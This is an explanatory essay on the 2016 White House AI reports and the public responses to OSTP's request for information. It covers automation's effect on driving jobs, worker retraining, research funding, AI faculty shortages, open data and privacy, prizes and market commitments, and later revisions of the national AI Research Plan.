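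Estimates of how many US jobs machines could take over differ mainly because researchers counted different things. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford asked AI experts which occupations machines could take over, and arrived at 47 percent of jobs. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks within each job. Their estimate was 9 percent, because a machine that can do half of a bookkeeper's tasks changes the job without eliminating it.

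Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment. Closing or shrinking businesses already destroyed about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, and other businesses created slightly more. Spread evenly over ten to twenty years, even 47 percent comes to 0.6 to 1.2 percent a quarter. This comparison somewhat understates the disruption, because a driver whose whole occupation disappears has to learn a new one, while a cook whose restaurant closes can look for work at another.

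White House economists made their own estimate of how many driving jobs automated vehicles might replace or substantially change. They multiplied the number of jobs in each occupation by the share that might be affected.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 | Share at risk | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,000 | 80–100% | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
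| School and special bus drivers | 506,000 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
| City and long-distance bus drivers | 169,000 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |

The total is 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, before counting any new ones. School buses have a low share because someone still has to look after the children.

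The economists expected automation to hurt low-paid workers most. Using Frey and Osborne's data, they wrote that it would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour and 4 percent of those paying over $40. Their chart labels these figures as median probabilities, which are not shares of jobs. The OECD researchers found a similar pattern for education. About 44 percent of Americans who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

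The Executive Office set out three strategies: to invest in AI, to educate and train people for new jobs, and to support workers who lose theirs. The main federal training programme reached about 175,000 people a year. At that rate, retraining only the drivers in the table would take 13 to 18 years. Raising the budget from $3 billion to $18 billion would pay to train another 2.5 million people a year, at $6,000 each.

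Support for workers included better unemployment benefits, a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and wage insurance, which replaces up to half of the pay someone loses by taking a lower-paid job. A trucker whose pay falls from $20 an hour to $15 would get back up to $2.50 an hour.

The Executive Office rejected a universal basic income as a replacement for existing benefits. It quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, who argued that such a policy gives up on keeping people in work, when the difficulty is matching them with new jobs. This is a reasonable objection to scrapping other benefits, but Nicholson had suggested a basic income partly to pay for people's time in retraining, which serves Furman's aim of keeping them in work. The Executive Office also discussed the possibility, which it called speculative, that AI replaces much of human work and a very small group takes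 most of the gains. It said that job losses far beyond past experience would need a more aggressive response.

The Executive Office suggested wage insurance for people who lose their jobs to automation, but Congress has not adopted it. The Office also suggested extending Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, to those who lose them to automation. The programme stopped taking new applications in July 2022.

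### Employment ten years on

A decade, the shorter of the two horizons, has now passed, and the truck driver's warning has not yet come true. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 2 million heavy truck drivers in May 2024, up from under 1.7 million in 2015. This doesn't refute the White House economists, who warned that adoption could take decades.

Their expectation about who would be most exposed looks weaker. They thought highly educated workers were protected because machines could not yet match human creativity, judgement or general intelligence. As of 2026, AI writes software and proves theorems, while people still do most truck driving.

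The OECD researchers' reasoning implies that this need not eliminate a programmer's job, because writing code is only one of its tasks. Someone still has to find out what customers want and check that the program does it.

The Executive Office's main advice to young people was to get more education, including computer science for every schoolchild. It relied on figures in which a degree protected workers almost completely from automation. Those figures are now out of date about which tasks machines can do.

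## Research, training, data sets and prizes

In the Notice, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) asked for views on AI research and on the tools, technologies and training it needs. Topics 5 to 10 covered research, training, data and ways of paying for results. Topic 7 raised the difficulty of finding people to teach computer science at universities, without whom advice to study the subject is of little use.

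Some respondents may never have seen the topics on data sets and prizes. Terry Bollinger, respondent 49 in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's file, answered from the list on the submission website, which left out both and had only nine entries. Respondent 38 also counted nine topics, while Andrew Olney of the University of Memphis, respondent 32, quoted all eleven. A shortage of answers on data sets or prizes is therefore poor evidence that people thought them unimportant.

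The Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists agree on ambitious research and find funding for it, co-hosted the Washington workshop in June and then responded to the request. Wright (2016), in *The Future of AI*, directed readers to that response for the outcome of the workshop. The workshop's themes were cities, the environment, health and public welfare, all of which are in the Research Plan's list of areas that deserve federal money. A footnote in the plan cites the workshop's presentations, so the consortium's influence is easier to trace through the workshop than through its written response.

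### Fundamental questions and research gaps

The White House asked for fundamental questions under topic 5 and gaps in research under topic 6. A fundamental question isn't a gap if thousands of people are already working on it, and a gap can be as mundane as a missing file format. Many respondents didn't distinguish between the two. Ernie Feiteira of the insurer Liberty Mutual gave AI's effect on jobs as a fundamental question, and Wilson Engel, a company chief executive, answered topic 6 by proposing a new research agency.

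Stefano Albrecht of the University of Texas at Austin addressed only topic 5 and named two problems. The first is scale, because methods that work on small problems often fail on realistic ones. If each agent can choose among five actions, three agents have 125 possible combinations of actions and ten agents have nearly 10 million. The second is integration, because researchers study planning, vision and learning separately, but a useful robot needs all of them at once.

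Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted a complete computational account of human intelligence. They thought that people, unlike other species, can build complex symbolic descriptions and so tell stories. They therefore argued that nobody should deploy an autonomous agent that can affect others' welfare unless it can give a coherent account of its reasons, which others can challenge as they would in court. They conceded that a neural network contains only numbers, but people have a similar limitation. A man can't justify perceiving a smell of gas, though he can explain that it made him wake the neighbours. A language model can now produce such an account on request, but the account may not describe the computation that led to the decision.

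Strategy 1 of the Research Plan is to make long-term investments in AI research, and Strategy 2 is to develop methods for people and AI to work together. The two strategies cover most of what these respondents raised.

| Problem | Raised by | Place in the Research Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that fail at realistic scale | Albrecht | Strategy 1, on teams of AI systems |
| General-purpose AI | Olney | Strategy 1, on general AI |
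| Learning from a single trial | Olney | Strategy 1, on human-like AI |
| Machines that explain themselves | Winston and Sussman | Strategy 1, on human-like AI, and Strategy 4 |
| Conversation that takes account of the speaker's goals | Roger Schank | Strategy 2, on language processing |

The match is close, but these problems were well known. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, led the task force that wrote the plan, and its members could have listed the problems without help.

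Respondents were better at naming problems than at choosing methods. Schank complained that serious work on representing knowledge had stopped in the mid-1980s, when researchers turned to large, shallow collections of words. David Colleen of SapientX thought AI research was "stuck in the mud" and wanted the government to move money from data mining to computational linguistics. Both correctly said that machines could not hold a proper conversation. Machines can now, because companies trained statistical models on enormous amounts of text, which is much closer to what the two men criticised than to what they wanted.

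In the Research Plan, the National Science and Technology Council divides AI into a first wave of handwritten rules, a second wave of machine learning, and a possible third wave of systems that build explanatory models. The council expected AI to become more general through the third wave, but most of the progress towards general capability has come from making second-wave systems much bigger.

### The test for federal money

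The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. In the Report, the National Science and Technology Council gives a preliminary estimate of $1.2 billion for 2016. Under the Research Plan, such money should go to work that industry is unlikely to fund itself.

The reasoning is that a company bears the whole cost of basic research but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $50 million to the country, but the company that does it gains only $6 million because rivals can use the results. The company would lose $4 million, so it won't start the project, although the country would be $40 million better off. Timing makes the problem worse because few companies plan 15 years ahead, and researchers told officials that major advances in computer science take at least that long to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity.

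One example in the plan easily passes the test. The National Science Foundation paid for research on using game theory to schedule patrols, and Los Angeles airport has used the resulting software since 2008. In a simplified version, a patrol can guard only one of two terminals at a time, and an attacker gains 3 points by hitting the first unguarded or 1 point by hitting the second unguarded. If the patrol always guards the first, the attacker hits the second and gains 1. If it instead chooses at random, guarding the first three-quarters of the time and the second otherwise, the attacker's expected gain falls to 0.75 at either terminal. The main customers for such software are public agencies, so a company would have had little reason to pay for the theory.

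Other items pass the test less easily. Strategy 1 includes better hardware for AI, though Google had announced its own AI chip five months before the plan came out. Strategy 2 includes language processing, on which companies have since spent far more than the government. Officials applying the test have to predict what industry will do, and in a fast-moving field they will often be wrong.

A wrong prediction doesn't always waste the money, though. DARPA paid for work on a software assistant that learns from its user. With DARPA's encouragement, a company called Siri set out in 2007 to sell the technology, and Apple bought the company in 2010. The government's early funding led industry to pay for the later stages.

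The Report cites research suggesting that the country spends only a quarter to a half of what it should on research and development. That estimate covers public and private spending in all fields, so it doesn't show how much should go to AI. In Recommendation 13, the council asks the government to prioritise basic and long-term AI research and says the nation would benefit from a "steady increase" in funding, but it does not name an amount.

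*White House OSTP Report* (Wright and Hager, 2016) listed this among the recommendations of particular interest to computing researchers, who would receive much of the money. Stephen Thaler of Imagination Engines, respondent 48, criticized that arrangement. He thought officials were bad at identifying the important questions and suggested that AI choose them, which would bypass the "buddy network" of academia and reward patent holders like himself.

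### Teachers, students and other disciplines

Rising enrolment and high salaries in industry worsen each other's effects. Suppose a department has 20 professors and 600 students, or 30 per professor. If enrolment rises by half and four professors leave for technology companies, the remaining 16 have 900 students, or about 56 each. The extra teaching cuts into their research time, which gives them another reason to leave. The department also has four fewer doctoral supervisors, so it will train fewer possible replacements, and companies will try to hire those too.

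Colleen warned that whole computer science departments could collapse. Olney also blamed the lure of industry, but added that universities offered too few prospects of their own, a problem that more students would not fix. Engel wanted federal grants for teaching, scholarships and computers, including money for community colleges to offer two-year degrees in AI. Bollinger expected AI to do much of the training and thought the line between teaching people and helping them do their job would blur.

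The council treated the loss of professors mainly as the universities' problem. The Report lists recruiting and keeping faculty among the roles of academic institutions, and notes that industrial salaries were growing faster than academic ones. It lists the federal roles as supporting graduate students, funding research on the curriculum and accrediting courses. Supporting graduate students increases the supply of possible professors, but gives them no reason to choose a university over a company.

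In Recommendation 14, the council asks for a study of how to increase the size, quality and diversity of the AI workforce. Women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates, down from 37 percent in 1984, and 13.7 percent of people at a leading AI conference in 2015. Strategy 7 of the Research Plan is also to understand workforce needs better. The government had good reason to begin with a study, because it had no official data on AI researchers and relied on press reports of a shortage. But a study takes time, and Colleen had described a problem that was already getting worse. According to the Computing Community Consortium, the shortage was still an issue in March 2025, when its parent body, the Computing Research Association, was asking the government to strengthen the supply of AI talent.

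On topic 8, how to encourage research across disciplines, respondents disagreed about the obstacle. Olney thought it was education, because computer scientists are often narrow and people in other fields know too little about computing. Everyone, Olney argued, should learn some computing early. Schank thought it was a lack of money and introductions, and wanted funders to pair AI researchers with people who have practical knowledge, such as doctors, engineers and travel agents. Bollinger wanted individual researchers to talk to each other directly, because the small details experts exchange can matter more than agreements between institutions.

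Mark Finlayson of Florida International University wanted funding for social scientists in particular. He argued that AI's leading figures had no training in economics or politics and were "dangerously ignorant" of the harm technology had done. Strategy 3 of the plan, on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, partly addresses this concern by calling for work that includes economists, lawyers and ethicists. But much of the research it describes is technical, such as a design in which one AI system acts and a second checks whether each action is legal and ethical. The second system would need a precise statement of ethics, and the council admits that ethical principles are vague and differ between cultures.

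Shannon Vallor of Santa Clara University, respondent 50, found it "striking and concerning" that OSTP's announcement did not mention the ethics of AI research. In Recommendation 18, the council asks schools and universities to include ethics, security, privacy and safety in their courses on AI and computer science. It also explains that courses are not enough, using the example of a company's photo-captioning model that labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas, although its developers did not intend this and it was accurate on most photos. To prevent this, the developers needed both good intentions and tests of how the model labelled faces.

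The government later funded some of the joint work respondents had wanted. Starting in 2020, the National Science Foundation set up university-led AI research institutes, many of which apply AI to another field, such as farming or weather forecasting.

### Data sets

Respondents who wrote about data asked for four different things:

- **City records.** Chris Nicholson of Skymind wanted cities to use sensor logs and records of past breakdowns to predict the next ones. He also wanted the government to collect high-quality data sets and publish them.
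- **Health records.** Engel asked for a massive set of real patient data without personal information. He wanted the errors left in, because AI has to learn to cope with them.
- **Repositories.** Olney thought researchers already shared data willingly and that the government could best help by paying for somewhere to keep it.
- **A replacement for PDF.** Daniel Bryant, a software engineer and respondent 4, wanted a universal document format designed for machines to read.

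Unlike the other requests, Bryant's would produce no new data. A PDF file mainly records where to put marks on a page, so what a reader sees as a table may be stored only as numbers and their positions. A scanned page is stored only as a picture. Software then has to guess the letters and layout, and its mistakes end up in the training data. The problem is smaller now because current AI models read most PDF files well enough for ordinary use, but nobody has replaced the format.

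Nicholson's model for a public data set was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It was the basis of the contest that the council used to show how fast image recognition was improving. A shared data set lets small teams train on data they could never afford to collect, and it lets everyone compare results on the same test.

Strategy 6, on standards and benchmarks, covers the second benefit. The council's best example is a programme that a government standards institute began in 1992 to test methods of searching text. More than 250 groups have taken part. The institute also tests face recognition on images it withholds from developers, so that they can't tune their software to the answers.

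In Recommendation 2, the council asks agencies to prioritise open training data and suggests an "Open Data for AI" initiative to release a significant number of government data sets. The reason, given in Strategy 5, is that progress would suffer if only a few organisations had good data. Since 2019, federal law has required agencies to publish their public data in machine-readable form by default, which also addresses part of Bryant's complaint.

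The council limits Recommendation 2 to data that agencies can release without compromising privacy or trade secrets, and it warns in the Research Plan that techniques for removing identities have limits. Engel's health records are an example of the risk. Suppose a hospital in a town of 10,000 removes every name but leaves each patient's sex and date of birth. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date, so roughly 84 percent of residents share theirs with no one else in town. Anyone who knows a neighbour's date of birth could probably find her records.

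The hospital could publish only the year of birth. That leaves 160 combinations with about 62 people in each, but a researcher could no longer tell a newborn from an eleven-month-old. Under Strategy 6, the council suggests that an agency could instead keep sensitive data in a secure environment where researchers come to work. This protects people better than publication does, but the agency decides who gets in, so the data are less open than Nicholson wanted.

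### Prizes and purchasing

Topic 10 covered how prizes and Advanced Market Commitments could speed up useful applications of AI. Both differ from ordinary purchasing in who loses money when something goes wrong.

| Method | When the sponsor pays | Who loses if the product never works | Who loses if it works but few people want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive prize | When someone meets the target | The entrants | The winner, once the prize money runs out |
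| Advanced Market Commitment | When a product meets the agreed terms | The developers | The sponsor if it promised to buy, the developer if it promised only a subsidy |
| Ordinary purchasing | On delivery, or during development | The government, for anything already paid | The government |

DARPA's race for driverless vehicles shows how a prize works. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished a desert course fastest. None finished, so DARPA kept its money and the teams bore their own costs. It offered $2 million the next year, and five vehicles finished, a result it would have missed if it had given up after the first race. Olney had this sort of difficulty in mind when he wrote that prizes might help if they are large and don't expire, since an impossible deadline won't produce good results.

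OSTP's example in the Notice was training for low- and moderate-income workers. A sponsor could, for instance, promise a developer $1,000 for each worker whose earnings rise by at least $5,000 a year after a course, up to 10,000 workers. The sponsor would pay at most $10 million, and nothing if no worker's earnings rose by that much.

The developer's risk depends on how well the course works. If the course costs $2 million to create and $500 per trainee, and 80 percent of trainees succeed, the developer has to train 12,500 people to reach the limit. It spends $8.25 million and makes a profit of $1.75 million. If only half succeed, each trainee brings in $500 on average, which only covers the training, and the developer never recovers its $2 million. A small company might not be able to take that risk, even with a good idea.

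The sponsor can still pay for rises that the course did not cause. If 30 percent of the 12,500 trainees would have got the same rise without the course, the sponsor pays the developer $3.75 million for those rises. It has then paid $1,600 for each of the 6,250 workers the course helped. The developer also has a reason to pick applicants who are already likely to do well. The sponsor can avoid both problems by running a randomised trial, as the council wanted for the Navy's digital tutor, and paying only for the difference between those who took the course and those who did not.

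Other respondents preferred methods that leave more of the risk with the government. Nicholson answered topic 10 by asking for grants, which a funder pays whether or not the work succeeds. His suggestions included supporting AI tools for the programming language Java, which was also his company's business. Anthony Samir, a radiologist at Harvard Medical School, suggested using health insurance payments to reward organisations that adopt AI. This would create a market quickly, but because the payments would reward use, a hospital could collect them for a system that does nothing for its patients.

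The council says in the Report that federal policies "may include" prizes, ambitious public challenges and being an early customer for AI. None of its 23 recommendations covers prizes or early purchasing, and it does not discuss Advanced Market Commitments alongside them. The council had grounds to recommend such a commitment, since it wanted better training for low-paid workers and complained that the Labor Department had little money for research. A commitment would have suited the department because it costs nothing if it fails.

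### The Research Plan after 2016

The government has revised the Research Plan twice. For the first revision, officials asked for comments in September and October 2018, as NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018) records. In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI, and that year the National Science and Technology Council issued an updated plan, which kept all seven strategies and added an eighth, on public-private partnerships. Next TV's *White House Updates AI R&D Plan* described coordination among government, industry and universities as the update's new emphasis. The Biden administration's revision of May 2023 kept all eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration.

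Every original strategy survived under presidents of both parties. That is a sign of agreement, but the strategies were also easy to keep. They are broad, and the plan sets no budgets and lets each agency choose its own research. An administration could endorse long-term research and still cut its funding. Strategy 7 survived for seven years as a modest aim to "better understand" workforce needs.

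Work on another version began in 2025. In May the Computing Community Consortium called the government's request for comments a crucial opportunity for computing researchers to shape AI research. The response it wrote with its parent association stressed that AI and the other sciences depend on each other, according to the consortium's *CRA and CCC Respond to OSTP RFI on Developing an AI R&D* (2025). Topic 8 of the 2016 request had covered the same subject. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for OSTP to lead the new version.
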